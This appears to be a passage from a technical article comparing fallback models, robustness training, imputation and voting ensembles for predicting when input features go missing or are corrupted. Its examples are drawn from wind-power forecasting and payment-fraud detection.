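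Adding up a fixed correction for each missing input is sometimes wrong. If two suppliers both report the age of an account, losing one shouldn't change the weight on the payment history, but losing both should. Bertsimas and colleagues therefore also consider corrections for combinations of missing inputs, and a version that groups the patterns of missing inputs and uses separate weights for each group. In their tests, the adaptive methods did about as well as filling in the missing values when inputs went missing at random, and up to 2% better on real data when inputs did not go missing at random.

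Bertsimas and colleagues also prove a bound on the average squared error:

average error ≤ *σ*² + 8*b* + *c* × max(*σ*², *L*) × *p* × (1 + log *n*)/*n*

where *σ*² is the variance of the noise, *b* limits how far the best model of the chosen kind is from the truth, *L* limits the size of the true predictions, *p* is the number of coefficients and *n* is the number of training cases. More adaptive weights reduce *b* but increase *p*, so they pay off only with enough data.

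An operator can't use this bound to predict a model's error during an outage. The theorem doesn't give a value for the constant *c*, and it assumes the right prediction is linear within each pattern of missing inputs. The bound also covers only the average error, weighted by how often each pattern occurs, so the error under a rare pattern could be far higher.

### Splitting the patterns into sets

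In *Learning Data-Driven Uncertainty Set Partitions for Robust and Adaptive Energy Forecasting*, Stratigakos and Andrianesis (2025) combine worst-case training with adaptive weights. They assume that the training data are complete and that inputs go missing only in live use, as in the fraud example. Their method starts with a single set containing every pattern within the budget.

1. Train a model for the mildest pattern in the set, which at first is the one with nothing missing. The loss of this model on validation data (cases that developers hold back from fitting and use to make choices during training) is the set's lower loss.
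2. Search for the most damaging pattern. Remove each input in turn, keep the removal that gives the highest loss, and repeat with the remaining inputs until the budget runs out or the loss falls.
3. Adjust the weights to reduce the loss under that pattern, then search again, because another pattern may now be the worst. Stop when the worst loss found on the validation data no longer improves. This is the set's upper loss.
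4. Calculate the relative gap, which is (upper loss − lower loss) / lower loss. A large gap means that some patterns in the set may do much worse than the mildest one.
5. Take the set with the largest gap and find the input whose removal does the most damage to the model from step 1. Split the set into the patterns where this input is present and those where it is missing. Update the losses and repeat until every gap is small or there are as many sets as the developers want.

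After a split, in the set where the input is present, the lower loss stays the same because the mildest pattern is unchanged, and the upper loss falls because the worst patterns no longer lack that input. In the set where the input is missing, the upper loss stays the same and the lower loss rises, because developers train a new model for step 1 without that input.

When a request arrives with inputs missing, the system looks up the set that contains that pattern of missing inputs. If the pattern is the mildest in its set, the system uses the model trained for exactly that pattern in step 1. Otherwise, it uses the weights from step 3. The lookup takes almost no time, and the system needs no training during the outage.

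The search in step 2 is greedy: it makes the most damaging choice at each stage and never reconsiders it. With 24 inputs, it scores the model at most 24 + 23 + … + 1 = 300 times, although there are almost 17 million patterns of missing inputs. In *Towards Resilient Energy Forecasting*, Stratigakos, Andrianesis and colleagues (2024) had earlier solved worst-case problems with linear programming and got results similar to retraining. The next section discusses this comparison.

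### The wind-power test

Stratigakos and Andrianesis tested the method on eight neighbouring wind plants in New York State, using readings taken every 15 minutes in 2018. They predicted the output of one 100-megawatt plant from the latest three readings of all eight plants, a total of 24 inputs that could go missing. The model also received a weather-based forecast that was always available. With no readings missing, the linear model's root mean squared error 15 minutes ahead was 2.58% relative to actual output.

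The first two splits show which readings mattered. The table multiplies the losses by 100.

| Patterns in the set | Lower loss | Upper loss | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All patterns | 0.08 | 5.05 | 61.21 |
| Target plant's latest reading present | 0.08 | 0.28 | 2.40 |
| Target plant's latest reading missing | 0.14 | 4.71 | 32.42 |
| Same, but a neighbouring plant's latest reading present | 0.14 | 0.52 | 2.71 |
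| Both latest readings missing | 0.19 | 4.71 | 23.26 |

If the target plant's latest reading arrives, the loss is at most 0.28, even if the other 23 inputs are missing. If that reading is missing but the latest reading from a highly correlated neighbour arrives, the loss is at most 0.52. Most of the risk is therefore in patterns where both readings are missing, and the method then splits those.

The relative gaps are ratios, although the paper labels them as percentages. For all patterns together, the paper's losses give (5.05 − 0.08)/0.08, or about 62, which matches the reported 61.21 apart from rounding and is more than 6,000% as a percentage. The distinction matters most for the final results, where a gap of 1.64 means that the upper loss is still 2.64 times the lower one, not almost equal to it as 1.64% would imply.

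The researchers then simulated frequent, long gaps. In each 15-minute period, a plant that was reporting had a 20% chance of going silent, and a silent plant had a 90% chance of staying silent. The average gap therefore lasted two and a half hours, and each plant was silent about two-thirds of the time.

| Number of sets | Error 15 minutes ahead | Largest relative gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.06% | 61.21 |
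| 20 | 7.51% | 2.58 |
| 50 | 7.45% | 1.89 |
| 100 | 7.43% | 1.64 |

Twenty sets removed more than half of the error, and another 80 made almost no difference. This suggests that losing a few inputs causes most of the avoidable error, so developers may not need separate weights for most patterns. The remaining error is nearly three times the error on complete data, though some of that increase is unavoidable.

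The choice of sets also affects the error. Earlier methods grouped patterns by the number of missing inputs, which gives 25 sets here. Ten learned sets had a 39% lower error than those 25 at the 15-minute horizon, averaged over all simulated gap lengths and frequencies. When each gap lasted only one reading, though, the standard practice of repeating the last measured output did best, slightly ahead of the adaptive models.

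Missing readings mattered less for longer forecasts because these relied more on the weather. With ten sets and the same frequent, long gaps, missing data raised the error by 5.56 percentage points for forecasts 15 minutes ahead but by only 1.71 points for forecasts four hours ahead. A neural network with similar corrections in each layer gave broadly the same results.

### Is the upper loss a guarantee?

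The upper loss is an estimate, and the real loss can exceed it. The greedy search may miss the worst pattern, because losing two inputs together can do harm even if losing either one alone does not. Suppose a model gives *u* and *v* weights of 1.5 each and the budget allows both to fail. Its error is 1.15 with both inputs present and 0.70 with either one missing, so the search stops at once and returns 1.15 as the worst case, although the error with both missing is 3.85.

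The upper loss is also uncertain because it is estimated from validation data. In the wind test, these data covered about four weeks, and a different four weeks would have given a different estimate. Developers keep the weights with the lowest upper loss on the same data, which makes the estimate slightly optimistic. The upper loss is an average over cases, so the error on a single forecast may be much larger.

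Cases that arrive during a failure may also be unusual. *Missing data in wind farm time series* (Tawn, Browell and Dinwoodie, 2020) found that gaps in real wind-farm data were related to the output being forecast. The simulated gaps had no such relation, so a real outage could produce errors that the test didn't show.

With few feature groups, developers can get a statistical bound for declared absences by skipping the search and running a masking test for every pattern on fresh held-out data. Three groups give seven patterns. To be 95% confident that all seven intervals are right at once, developers can calculate each at 99.3% confidence, which raises the multiplier in the usual formula from 1.96 to about 2.69. Even with ten groups and 1,023 patterns, the multiplier is only about 4.06, which makes the margin of error roughly twice that of a single 95% interval. The upper ends of the intervals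 bound the average loss in every pattern, provided that the cases in the outage resemble the held-out ones.

An adaptive plan can also fail if its budget is too small. *Overfitting in Adaptive Robust Optimization* (2025) gives a small energy-planning example in which an adaptive plan does better than a fixed one under the conditions it was designed for, but can break basic constraints outside them, which the fixed plan never does. The paper recommends planning for a wider range of conditions wherever a violation would be serious. For a prediction model, this would mean testing patterns with more missing inputs than anyone expects.

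Stratigakos and Andrianesis replace every missing input with 0, so their upper loss doesn't cover corrupted inputs, which arrive with the wrong value. Neither adaptive weights nor missing-input indicators help with corruption. If *v* gets stuck at 3 in the two-input example, the adaptive model's error is 10.25, the same as the main model's. Training for missing inputs can even make a model more vulnerable to corrupted ones. The model with fixed worst-case weights has an error of 18.04 in the same example, because its training raised the weight on *v* to 1.38.

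### Voting across feature groups

The voting method of Hammoudeh and Lowd, called feature partition aggregation, does cover corruption. Each model has its own block of features, and one changed vote narrows the winner's lead by at most two. So the number of blocks that can fail without changing the result is

(votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up) / 2, rounded down

with one vote subtracted from the lead first if a tie would go to the runner-up. The values in the corrupted blocks don't matter, and nobody has to notice the corruption.

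In the fraud example, three suppliers would give three models. Corrupting any one supplier could not change the result of a unanimous vote, but corrupting one in the majority could flip a 2–1 vote. Suppose the company adds two suppliers and tests the five models on ten held-out payments.

| Models that are right | Payments | Corrupted suppliers the result can survive |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 4 | 2 |
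| 4 of 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 of 5 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 of 5 | 1 | Already wrong |

The vote is right on nine payments, so its accuracy is 90%. If any one supplier sends wrong values, the vote remains right on at least the seven payments with four or five correct votes. The certified accuracy, the share of cases certain to remain right, is therefore 70% for one corrupted supplier. For two it is 40%, and for three there is no guarantee. One corrupted supplier can therefore lower accuracy on these payments by at most 20 percentage points. To apply this limit to future payments, developers need to add a margin of error and assume that the other suppliers' data will look the same as before.

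This bound assumes the worst supplier fails for each payment, so it often overstates the loss from a particular supplier's failure. To bound the loss from the bank alone, developers can assume that the bank's model always votes wrongly and recount the payments that still get a correct majority. A payment with three correct votes keeps its majority if the bank's model had already cast one of the two wrong votes.

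The method also works for numerical predictions if the system takes the median of the models' answers. If five models predict temperatures of 14, 15, 15, 16 and 19 degrees, the median is 15. If one model is corrupted, the median stays between 15 and 16 whatever value that model returns. With two corrupted models, it stays between 14 and 19. A single extreme value could move an average by any amount.

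Hammoudeh and Lowd tested this on a weather data set with 128 features, counting a prediction as right if it was within 3 degrees Celsius of the true temperature. The table shows certified accuracy when they divided the features at random among 11 or 31 models.

| Corrupted blocks | 11 models | 31 models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.5% | 67.1% |
| 1 | 78.9% | 61.9% |
| 3 | 58.9% | 52.7% |
| 6 | 0% | 36.8% |
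| 9 | 0% | 18.3% |

The researchers counted corrupted features, but the guarantee is the same if every feature in a block is corrupted, since each block has only one vote. With more models, the prediction can survive more corrupted blocks, but each block contains fewer features. Certified accuracy is 58.9% with three of 11 blocks corrupted but only 18.3% with nine of 31, although both are a little over a quarter of the features. A few strong models are therefore a better choice than many weak ones for operators who worry about losing a large share of their data.

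### The price of the vote

A single model with all the weather features was right 92.7% of the time. Accuracy fell to 85.3% with five models and 76.1% with 21, even with no corruption. On house prices, where a prediction within 15% counted as right, accuracy fell from 88.1% with one model to 84.6% with five and 65.5% with 21.

Part of this loss arises because no model can combine features from different blocks. In the fraud example, a large payment history might be reassuring for an old bank account and suspicious for a new one, but no single model would receive both facts. Hammoudeh and Lowd also tried giving each block to several models. With an 11-way split and one corrupted feature, this raised certified accuracy on the weather data from 78.9% to as much as 80.7%. However, a corrupted block then affects several votes, and the exact guarantee is much harder to calculate.

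Random blocks also favor the method more than real suppliers would. The guarantee is largest when all the models are about equally good, and random division tends to spread useful features evenly. A company can't choose how information is spread among its suppliers. If the device data alone predict fraud badly, the model trained on them will often vote wrongly and reduce the correct answer's lead before anything fails.

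Certified accuracy has the same weakness as ordinary accuracy when fraud is rare, so developers should count separately how many frauds the vote is certain to catch. The guarantee covers decisions, not rankings, so it doesn't apply directly to AUC or PR-AUC.

The guarantee covers corrupted features in both the training data and live requests. It doesn't cover wrong labels, because all the models learn from the same labels and a single wrong one could in theory change every vote. Dividing the training cases among the models as well would fix this, but each model would have less data to learn from.

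An older approach, randomized ablation, applies one model to as many as 100,000 random selections of features and takes a vote. Its guarantees hold only with high probability and don't cover the training data. *EnsembleSHAP* (2026) develops a way to explain such votes. If an attacker changes a prediction by altering a few features, the method is designed to rank those features among the most important. That could help engineers find a corrupted input, but it doesn't reduce the damage before they find it.

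### Fallback models inside robust ones

Both methods make the drop more predictable by adding components that, like a fallback model, ignore the failed inputs. When Stratigakos and Andrianesis split a set on an input, they train the new model for the "missing" side with that input always set to 0, so it is a fallback for that input. If they kept splitting until each pattern of missing inputs had its own set, they would have a fallback for every pattern.

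Even without any splitting, their worst-case training produced something close to a fallback model. With one set and fixed weights, the trained model gave all 24 readings weights near zero and relied on the weather forecast and a constant.

In a vote, each model uses only its own group of features, so it would be a fallback if all the other groups went missing. If the system knows that the bank data are missing, it can leave out the bank model's vote, and the other models' predictions don't change. A robust model can be predictable if it contains parts that work like fallbacks, even though Polleti and colleagues contrast predictable fallbacks with unpredictable robust models.

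A system that chooses a model according to which inputs are missing can keep its best model for ordinary requests, but the missing inputs must be identified first. Voting doesn't require this, but it lowers accuracy even when nothing is missing. In the weather test, voting among five models lowered accuracy by 7.4 percentage points. If inputs failed on only 0.48% of requests, as calls to British banks did, even a single model that got every affected prediction wrong would lose less than half a point on average. Voting therefore makes sense mainly where undetected corruption is common, or where a single bad episode would do so much harm that average accuracy hardly matters.

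## Which predicts better once the group is gone?

The model with the most predictable accuracy is not always the most accurate. Suppose that during a bank outage a fallback is certain to classify 80% of payments correctly, while a main model trained for missing inputs will classify between 82% and 86% correctly. The fallback is more predictable, but the main model is the better choice because even 82% is higher than 80%. In published tests, fallbacks usually predict better than an ordinary main model with filled-in values. Their advantage over a main model trained for missing inputs is much less clear.

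### The first broad comparison

Saar-Tsechansky and Provost compared three ways to handle inputs missing at prediction time. They used 15 data sets with 270 to 20,640 cases each, on subjects such as online shopping, credit and house prices. They fitted a decision tree to complete training data from each data set. In the test cases, they then deleted every input that appeared in the tree's top two levels, which are the inputs a tree relies on most.

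One method predicted each missing value from the other inputs, using a decision tree for categories and linear regression for numbers. Another, used in C4.5, averaged over every branch the missing input could have led to. The third was a fallback, a new tree fitted without the missing inputs.

The fallbacks lost an average of 3.76% of the accuracy they had with every input present, compared with 8.73% for predicted fill-in values and 12.98% for C4.5's method. Saar-Tsechansky and Provost repeated the test with logistic regression, to which C4.5's method doesn't apply, and with bagged trees, which combine the predictions of 30 trees, each fitted to a random resample of the training data.

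| Model | Data sets where the fallback beat predicted fill-in values | Average extra loss from predicted fill-in values | Data sets where the fallback beat C4.5's method | Average extra loss from C4.5's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single tree | 14 of 15 | 5.4% | 13 of 15 | 9.5% |
| 30 bagged trees | 12 of 15 | 5.5% | 14 of 15 | 6.6% |
| Logistic regression | 15 of 15 | 2.6% | – | – |

The extra losses for single trees are slightly larger than the difference between the averages above (8.73 − 3.76 = 4.97) because the paper's figures don't quite match.

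The fallbacks predicted better very consistently, but the size of their advantage varied a lot. Two data sets, on credit and cars, account for almost half of the total gap between single-tree fallbacks and predicted fill-in values. The median gap was 3.5% for single trees and 1.5% for logistic regression. The advantage was large on a data set called Downsize, where the fallback lost less than 1% of its accuracy while predicted fill-in values lost 10.97%.

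### Feature imputability

Much of this variation depends on how well the other inputs predict the missing one, which Saar-Tsechansky and Provost call feature imputability. In their simplest example, two inputs *A* and *B* are always equal to each other and to the outcome *C*. A decision tree needs only one of them, say *A*, and leaves out *B*.

If *A* goes missing, a fill-in model can recover it exactly from *B*, so the original tree makes no errors. A fallback fitted without *A* uses *B* and makes no errors either. But C4.5's method fails. It averages over the branches for *A*, and because the tree never splits on *B*, every case gets the same prediction.

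Averaging over all the branches predicts better when the other inputs contain no information about the missing one. A fill-in model can then only guess the most common value. In another of the paper's examples, this guess sends cases down a branch whose prediction is right 38% of the time, while averaging produces the opposite prediction, which is right 62% of the time.

The results follow this pattern. Saar-Tsechansky and Provost ranked the 15 data sets by a rough measure of imputability, which ranged from 0.26 to 0.98. Splitting their single-tree results into three groups of five gives these average losses beyond the fallback's:

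| Imputability | Predicted fill-in values | C4.5's method |
|---|---|---|
| Five lowest data sets | 11.5% | 4.1% |
| Middle five | 3.3% | 11.0% |
| Five highest | 1.4% | 13.3% |

Predicted fill-in values therefore do almost as well as a fallback when the missing inputs are largely redundant. When a supplier fails, that redundancy has to come from other suppliers' data. Developers can check for it beforehand by trying to predict each bank column from only the device data and the payment history.

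The test put filling in missing values at somewhat of a disadvantage, because the model that predicted one missing value often needed another missing input, which the researchers filled with its average or most common value. They could have trained a separate fill-in model for each pattern of missing inputs, but saw no reason to when the same effort would produce a fallback model.

### What the comparison leaves out

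In these experiments, the main model was trained only on complete data. The researchers deleted only inputs that mattered, did so without regard to the case's other values, and measured only accuracy. Under those conditions, the result is strong evidence that a fallback beats an ordinary main model with common fill-in methods. Later work supports this. *TabFSBench* found that retrained models did consistently better, and Sui and colleagues' text-only models beat the full models run without images in all 27 combinations they tested.

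Saar-Tsechansky and Provost also tried four business data sets that already had missing values in both the training and the test cases. They used C4.5's method to fit the models, so these models were trained on at least some missing values. The fallbacks were still more accurate on all four data sets, but by smaller margins. Predicted fill-in values lost between 0.5% and 3.4% more accuracy than the fallbacks, and C4.5's method lost between 0.5% and 3.0% more. It is hard to tell why the margins were smaller. Training on missing values may have helped, or the missing inputs may have mattered less than the ones the researchers deleted in the main experiments.

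None of the tests included a main model trained with deliberately blanked inputs, so they can't show whether robustness training would have closed the gap.

### Why one model can match every fallback

In theory, a model trained on filled-in data can predict as well as the best possible model for each missing pattern, given unlimited data and a learner flexible enough to approximate any function. Le Morvan, Josse and colleagues (2021) prove this in *What's a good imputation to predict with missing values?* for almost every smooth rule for choosing the fill-in values, even if inputs are more likely to be missing for some cases than for others. Josse and colleagues had proved a narrower version in 2019, for a constant fill-in value and a single input that can go missing. Bertsimas, Delarue and Pauphilet (2021) extended that version to a wider class of fill-in rules in *Simple Imputation Rules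 for Prediction with Missing Data*.

In the two-input example with a correlation of 0.8, suppose developers set *v* to exactly 0 in half of the training cases. A real reading of *v* is almost never exactly 0, so a flexible model can treat 0 as a code for "missing". It can predict 1.8*u* when *v* is 0 and *u* + *v* otherwise. Its error is 0.61 when *v* is missing, the same as the fallback's, and 0.25 when *v* is present, the same as the main model's.

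This doesn't contradict the 2007 experiments, because the theorem applies to models trained on data with missing values. A main model fitted only to complete data can't have learned that 0 stands for a missing value.

The proof also requires inputs that vary continuously, so that real values almost never equal the fill-in value. Defaults such as an age of 18 or "not new" also occur as real values, so a model that receives them needs a missing-input indicator as well.

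Even with continuous inputs, the best function can be hard to learn. In the example, when *u* is 1, the model should predict 1.8 if *v* is 0 but 1.001 if *v* is 0.001. A neural network whose output changes smoothly can only approximate this jump and may need a lot of data to do so, whereas a fallback model only has to learn 1.8*u*.

Better fill-in values can avoid the jump for linear models. Filling in 0.8*u* lets the main model predict 1.8*u* without any change. But this generally fails if the outcome is a curved function of the inputs. Suppose the outcome is *u*² + *v*², again with a correlation of 0.8. Filling in the best guess for *v* gives a prediction of *u*² + (0.8*u*)² = 1.64*u*². The true average is 1.64*u*² + 0.36, because *v* varies around that guess, which raises the average of *v*². Every prediction is therefore 0.36 too low, which adds 0.13 to the mean squared error. Le Morvan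 and colleagues prove that whenever the original function is wrong on the best-guess values in this way, the function that would be right on them has jumps.

They therefore recommend learning the fill-in values and the prediction together. They tested a neural network that does this on simulated data with 50 inputs, 100,000 training cases and half of all values missing. In all the settings they tried, it did better than every method that first filled in the values and then fitted a model. With 50 inputs there are about a quadrillion possible missing patterns, too many to fit a fallback model for each.

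### Does one model learn from more data?

Another advantage sometimes claimed for a shared model is that it can learn from every case. In *Wind energy forecasting with missing values within a fully conditional specification framework*, Wen, Pinson and colleagues (2022) object that a model retrained without the missing inputs learns from only part of the data.

This objection is weak if the training data are complete. In the fraud example, developers can delete the bank columns from every past payment, so the fallback trains on as many payments as the main model. The deleted columns would be of no direct use during the outage.

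The objection is stronger if past data also have gaps. A fallback that needs the device data and the payment history can't directly use a past payment that lacks the device data, whereas a model designed for gaps can. Wen and colleagues built such a model. It represents the joint distribution of the inputs and the outcome, and treats the outcome as one more missing value to fill in. On wind-power data from the United States, it did better than filling in the missing inputs first and then predicting, especially for probabilistic forecasts.

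A shared model can also learn from the fact that an input is missing. If fraud is more common among customers who refuse to connect their bank, a main model trained on data with the real gaps can learn this, whereas a fallback trained on everyone can't. But this helps only if the data go missing for the same reason in live use.

### How much do better fill-in values help?

If a model has learned from data with gaps, how well the gaps are filled matters little. In *Imputation for Prediction*, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2024) trained models on 19 data sets in which each value had a 20% or 50% chance of being missing. They filled the gaps in four ways, from simple averages to random forest predictions, and tried three kinds of model with and without indicators of which inputs were missing.

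They measured both the fill-in values and the final predictions by R², the share of variation explained. Raising the R² of the fill-in values by 0.1 typically raised the R² of the predictions by 0.01 or less. For XGBoost, the strongest of the three models, the average gain was about 0.0025 or less. At the 50% rate, the best fill-in method had an R² about 0.3 higher than simple averages, so switching to it would raise the R² of XGBoost's predictions by only about 0.0075.

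Developers who can't retrain the main model should take much more care over fill-in values than those who can. In the two-input example, filling in 0.8*u* instead of 0 cut the main model's error from 1.25 to 0.61. That model had learned only from complete data, so it treated every fill-in value as a real reading. Le Morvan and Varoquaux instead trained each model on values filled in by the same method used in the test, so it could learn how much weight to give them.

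Missing-input indicators generally improved predictions even though the gaps were completely random and unrelated to the outcome. Le Morvan and Varoquaux think that the indicator acts as a switch, which makes the jumps described above easier to learn. The benefit disappeared when they randomly reassigned the indicators among the inputs, so that the indicators still showed how many values were missing but not which ones.

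They also tested data in which the chance that a value was missing depended on the value itself. Better fill-in values helped even less on this data. Without an indicator of which values were missing, better fill-in values made predictions slightly worse on average for two of the three models, probably because a simple average is easier to tell apart from a real value.

In all these tests, values went missing individually, so most cases kept some inputs related to the missing ones. The tests also included no comparison with fallback models. But they suggest that a company that already trains its models on data with missing values would gain little from a more elaborate way of filling them in.

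### Energy forecasts

Researchers who forecast energy production have compared these approaches more directly, because their sensors often fail. Tawn and colleagues predicted the output of ten British wind farms two and a half hours ahead, using a linear model with 100 inputs. They simulated losing all data from some farms, several recent readings from one farm, and the latest reading from several farms at once. For each failure, they either retrained the model without the missing inputs or used a regression to fill them in.

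When whole farms stopped reporting, retraining was consistently better, and Tawn and colleagues recommend it for missing live inputs in general. They show the size of the advantage only in charts. Their linear model was quick enough to retrain whenever an input disappeared, so they didn't have to prepare fallbacks in advance.

The advantage is a little surprising for a linear model. If developers fit everything by ordinary least squares to the same rows, retraining and filling in by regression give exactly the same predictions, just as both give 1.8*u* in the two-input example. Tawn and colleagues suggest that estimating the missing values added error. But the gap may be partly due to their fitting method, the LASSO, which shrinks a model's weights towards zero and so breaks the equality.

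The results were different for gaps in the training data. When about 12% of those values were missing, discarding incomplete rows raised the forecast error by 19%. Filling the gaps with averages raised it by only 1.27%, and a more careful method, filling them several times with random plausible values, raised it by 0.72%. So it makes sense to fill gaps in the training data, even for a company that plans to use fallback models in live operation.

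Stratigakos and colleagues come closest to comparing fallbacks and robustness training directly. They trained linear models for the worst combination of missing inputs and tested them on forecasts of electricity prices, electricity demand, and wind and solar power. These models predicted better than models given filled-in values and about as well as models retrained without the missing inputs. In an earlier version of the work, *Making Energy Forecasting Resilient to Missing Features* (Stratigakos, Andrianesis and colleagues, 2022), the approach also protected against the loss of the most important input.

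In the two-input example, worst-case training had an error of 0.78, compared with 0.61 for a fallback. It may do better on energy data because they contain many overlapping inputs, such as successive readings from neighbouring plants. Suppose the outcome is 2*u* plus noise, and ten inputs are all identical to *u*. Training against the loss of any one of them gives each a weight of 4/19. The error is then 0.011 above the minimum, whether or not one is missing. With two copies instead of ten, it would be 0.44 above.

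This protection depends on inputs failing separately. If two suppliers each provided five of the ten copies, and either supplier could fail, the extra error would again be 0.44, while a fallback would have none. The energy results may therefore be too optimistic for a company that gets its data from a few large suppliers.

A model with adaptive weights can avoid much of this loss. Stratigakos and Andrianesis report that such models predict almost as well as models retrained for every pattern of missing features, an approach they consider the best but impractical.

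### Adapting a model after the failure

Operators sometimes have a trained model but not its training data, perhaps because they bought the model from another company, so they can't train a fallback or retrain the main model. Fully test-time adaptation is meant to improve such a model using only live cases whose outcomes are still unknown. Existing methods mostly adjust for changes in the distribution of the inputs and assume that all the inputs still arrive.

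In *Fully Test-Time Adaptation for Feature Decrement in Tabular Data*, Cheng, Jia and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when some input features are missing at test time. They tested four standard ways to handle the missing values: replacing them with zero, replacing them with the input's smallest value, treating them as a separate category, and following the default branch of a decision tree. These did little better than filling in random numbers.

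The comparison doesn't test replacing a missing input with its average, which developers would normally calculate from the training data. In *TabFSBench*, averages worked much better than zeros for a standard neural network. A company that sells a model could easily include the averages with it.

The paper instead proposes asking a large language model for a plausible value. The prompt describes the prediction task and the missing features, and the language model gives a realistic range for each feature and then a single value within it. Across 11 models and five classification data sets, this raised accuracy in 49 of the 55 combinations. Performance improved by about 5% on average over all nine data sets, but in the worst case accuracy fell by 12.4%. The method doesn't work if the features have no meaningful names.

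The method queries the language model once for the whole data set, so every case gets the same fill-in value. In the two-input example, even the best constant, 0, leaves an error of 1.25, about twice the fallback model's.

*Fully Test-Time Adaptation for Feature Decrement in Tabular Data* also proposes a second method, which trains a language model on rows of data written as text, some with features deliberately removed. It was about 3% more accurate than existing models. This training takes place before deployment and needs the original data, so it is a form of robustness training. The main experiments compare neither method with a fallback model retrained without the lost features, so a company that has its training data has no reason yet to prefer either method to a fallback.

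### Choosing an approach

A fallback is the safest choice when the absence is declared and developers have prepared for it. It has the simplest function to learn, and it leaves predictions on ordinary requests unchanged because the main model stays as it was. In the two-input example, the main model and its fallback predict better than the linear model trained on blanks, both when *v* arrives and when it is missing.

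A flexible main model with a missing-input indicator could match the fallback in both. It can also handle patterns of missing inputs that have no prepared fallback, which matters more when more inputs can fail separately. It may even predict better than a fallback if past data have many gaps, or if an input's absence is informative about the case and will remain so. Whether it matches the fallback depends on the data and the training, so developers should compare the two on the same masked cases.

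Filling in values without retraining is reasonable when the remaining groups predict the missing inputs well, or when only the latest reading in a series is missing. It is also the obvious option when nobody can retrain the model.

Silent corruption changes the comparison, because a fallback helps only with the requests that the system diverts to it. Suppose *v* gets stuck at 3, and the system detects this for some of the affected requests. For those, it either switches from the main model to the fallback or sets *v* to 0 for the model trained on blanks. On the requests it misses, the ordinary main model has an error of 10.25 and the model trained on blanks 3.18. The main model and its fallback have the lower average error during the failure only if the system catches more than 99.4% of the affected requests.

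The model trained on blanks has a higher error on every ordinary request. If the system never notices the stuck values, this model has the lower overall error only if they affect more than about 1.7% of requests. Developers who expect both kinds of failure can train the main model for missing inputs and add a fallback that takes over once the system detects the problem.

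## How many fallback models are needed?

A fallback can run only if all the inputs it uses have arrived, so different failures may need different fallbacks. With the three groups in the fraud example, developers could build six: three that each leave out one group and three that each use only one. In general, each of *N* groups is either in a model or not, which gives 2<sup>N</sup> combinations. One of these is the main model, which uses every group, and another has no inputs at all. The number of possible fallbacks is therefore

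2<sup>N</sup> − 2

This is 6 for three groups, 14 for four and 1,022 for ten. Polleti and colleagues give the maximum as *N* factorial, or *N* × (*N* − 1) × … × 1, which is the number of ways to put *N* groups in order. The two formulas happen to agree for two groups and for three, the number used in the paper's example. For four groups the factorial is 24, and for ten it is 3,628,800.

There can be far fewer feature groups than data suppliers. Trustly connects to thousands of banks, but a payment normally uses data from only one of them. A single fallback model that uses no bank data can therefore serve the customers of any bank whose data is unavailable.

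### The smallest set that covers every failure

Polleti and colleagues point out that *N* models, each using a single group, are enough to cover every failure that leaves at least one group available, because the model for that group can run. A smaller set would not be enough. If only the device data arrive, for example, only a model that needs nothing else can use them.

This set can lose a lot of accuracy. Suppose the outcome is the sum of ten unrelated inputs from ten suppliers, each with variance 1, plus noise with variance 0.25. If one supplier fails, a fallback that uses the other nine has a mean squared error of 1.25, but a single-group model has an error of 9.25. Adding up the predictions of the nine single-group models that can still run would eliminate the extra error in this example. But if the groups are related or interact, single-group models can't learn how to use them together.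 Single-group models work best when the suppliers provide much the same information.

### Choosing models by what they save

To reduce the number further, Polleti and colleagues suggest dropping a model if a smaller one performs about as well. Suppose one model uses feature groups B and C, and another uses only C. If their scores are within some tolerance of each other, developers keep only the C model, which also works when B fails. They should compare the C model with the best model for each failure it will cover, because small losses can add up to a large one if they compare it only with the next larger model. The tolerance should be larger than the margin of error in the scores.

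This rule treats every failure as equally important, but some are far more common than others. Suppose a fallback gets 6 more payments right in every 100 it handles. If 1% of requests need it, it raises average accuracy by 6 × 1% = 0.06 percentage points, but if 0.01% do, it raises accuracy by 0.0006 points. For a company that handles five million payments a month, the fallback prevents 3,000 mistakes a month in the first case and 30 in the second. If each mistake costs $100, preventing 30 saves $3,000 a month, which may or may not cover the cost of training, testing and maintaining another model.

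The table gives invented figures for the fraud example. The main model can always run with default values, so each gain is relative to running it that way.

| Missing groups | Share of requests | Accuracy with defaults | Accuracy of the best fallback | Gain in average accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 1% | 78% | 84% (device + history) | 0.0600 |
| Device | 0.2% | 83% | 86% (bank + history) | 0.0060 |
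| History | 0.1% | 80% | 83% (bank + device) | 0.0030 |
| Bank and device | 0.05% | 72% | 82% (history) | 0.0050 |
| Bank and history | 0.02% | 70% | 76% (device) | 0.0012 |
| Device and history | 0.01% | 74% | 80% (bank) | 0.0006 |

All six fallbacks together gain 0.0758 points, and the first provides 79% of that. The three models that each leave out one group gain 0.069 points, while the three that each use only one group gain 0.0468, even though they cover every failure. This may be why Trustly keeps a fallback for the loss of each critical group.

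With a tolerance of two points, the history model would replace the device-and-history model, because their accuracies are 82% and 84%. That would lower average accuracy by 2 × 1% = 0.02 points, which is more than the combined gain from the bank-and-history, bank-and-device, device, and bank models. A company could avoid this by applying the tolerance to average accuracy over all requests.

The value of a model also depends on which others the company already has. By itself, the history model would gain 0.045 points, mostly when only the bank data are missing. Once the company has the device-and-history model, the history model adds only 0.005 points. Saar-Tsechansky and Provost write the choice as an optimisation problem:

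choose the set of models that maximises the sum over patterns of (how often the pattern occurs × how well the best available model handles it)

subject to a limit on storage or computing time. If errors cost more in some failures than in others, developers can multiply each term by that cost.

With ten groups there are more than 10<sup>23</sup> ways to choose ten fallbacks, so developers can't check them all. A greedy method adds whichever model raises the sum most, recalculates the gains and repeats. From the table, it would choose the device-and-history model, then the bank-and-history model, then the history model. Polleti and colleagues leave such methods to future work but cite a 1978 paper by Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher, who proved that, for problems like this one, the greedy method achieves at least 63% of the largest possible gain for a given number of models.

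The frequencies are harder to estimate than the scores, especially for failures of several groups at once. In the table, the bank and device suppliers are both missing in 0.05% of requests, which is plausible if they share a cloud provider. If they failed independently, at roughly their separate rates in the table, the figure would be about 0.002%. Developers who multiply the separate failure rates may therefore greatly underestimate the value of the history model.

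### Storing some models and filling in the rest

Saar-Tsechansky and Provost tested a hybrid that stores fallback models for some patterns of missing inputs and fills in the missing values for the others. They used a data set of California house prices with eight inputs, which gives 256 possible patterns, including none missing and all missing. They assigned each pattern a random frequency and stored fallbacks for the most frequent ones. Storing even a few fallbacks improved accuracy considerably over filling in values alone.

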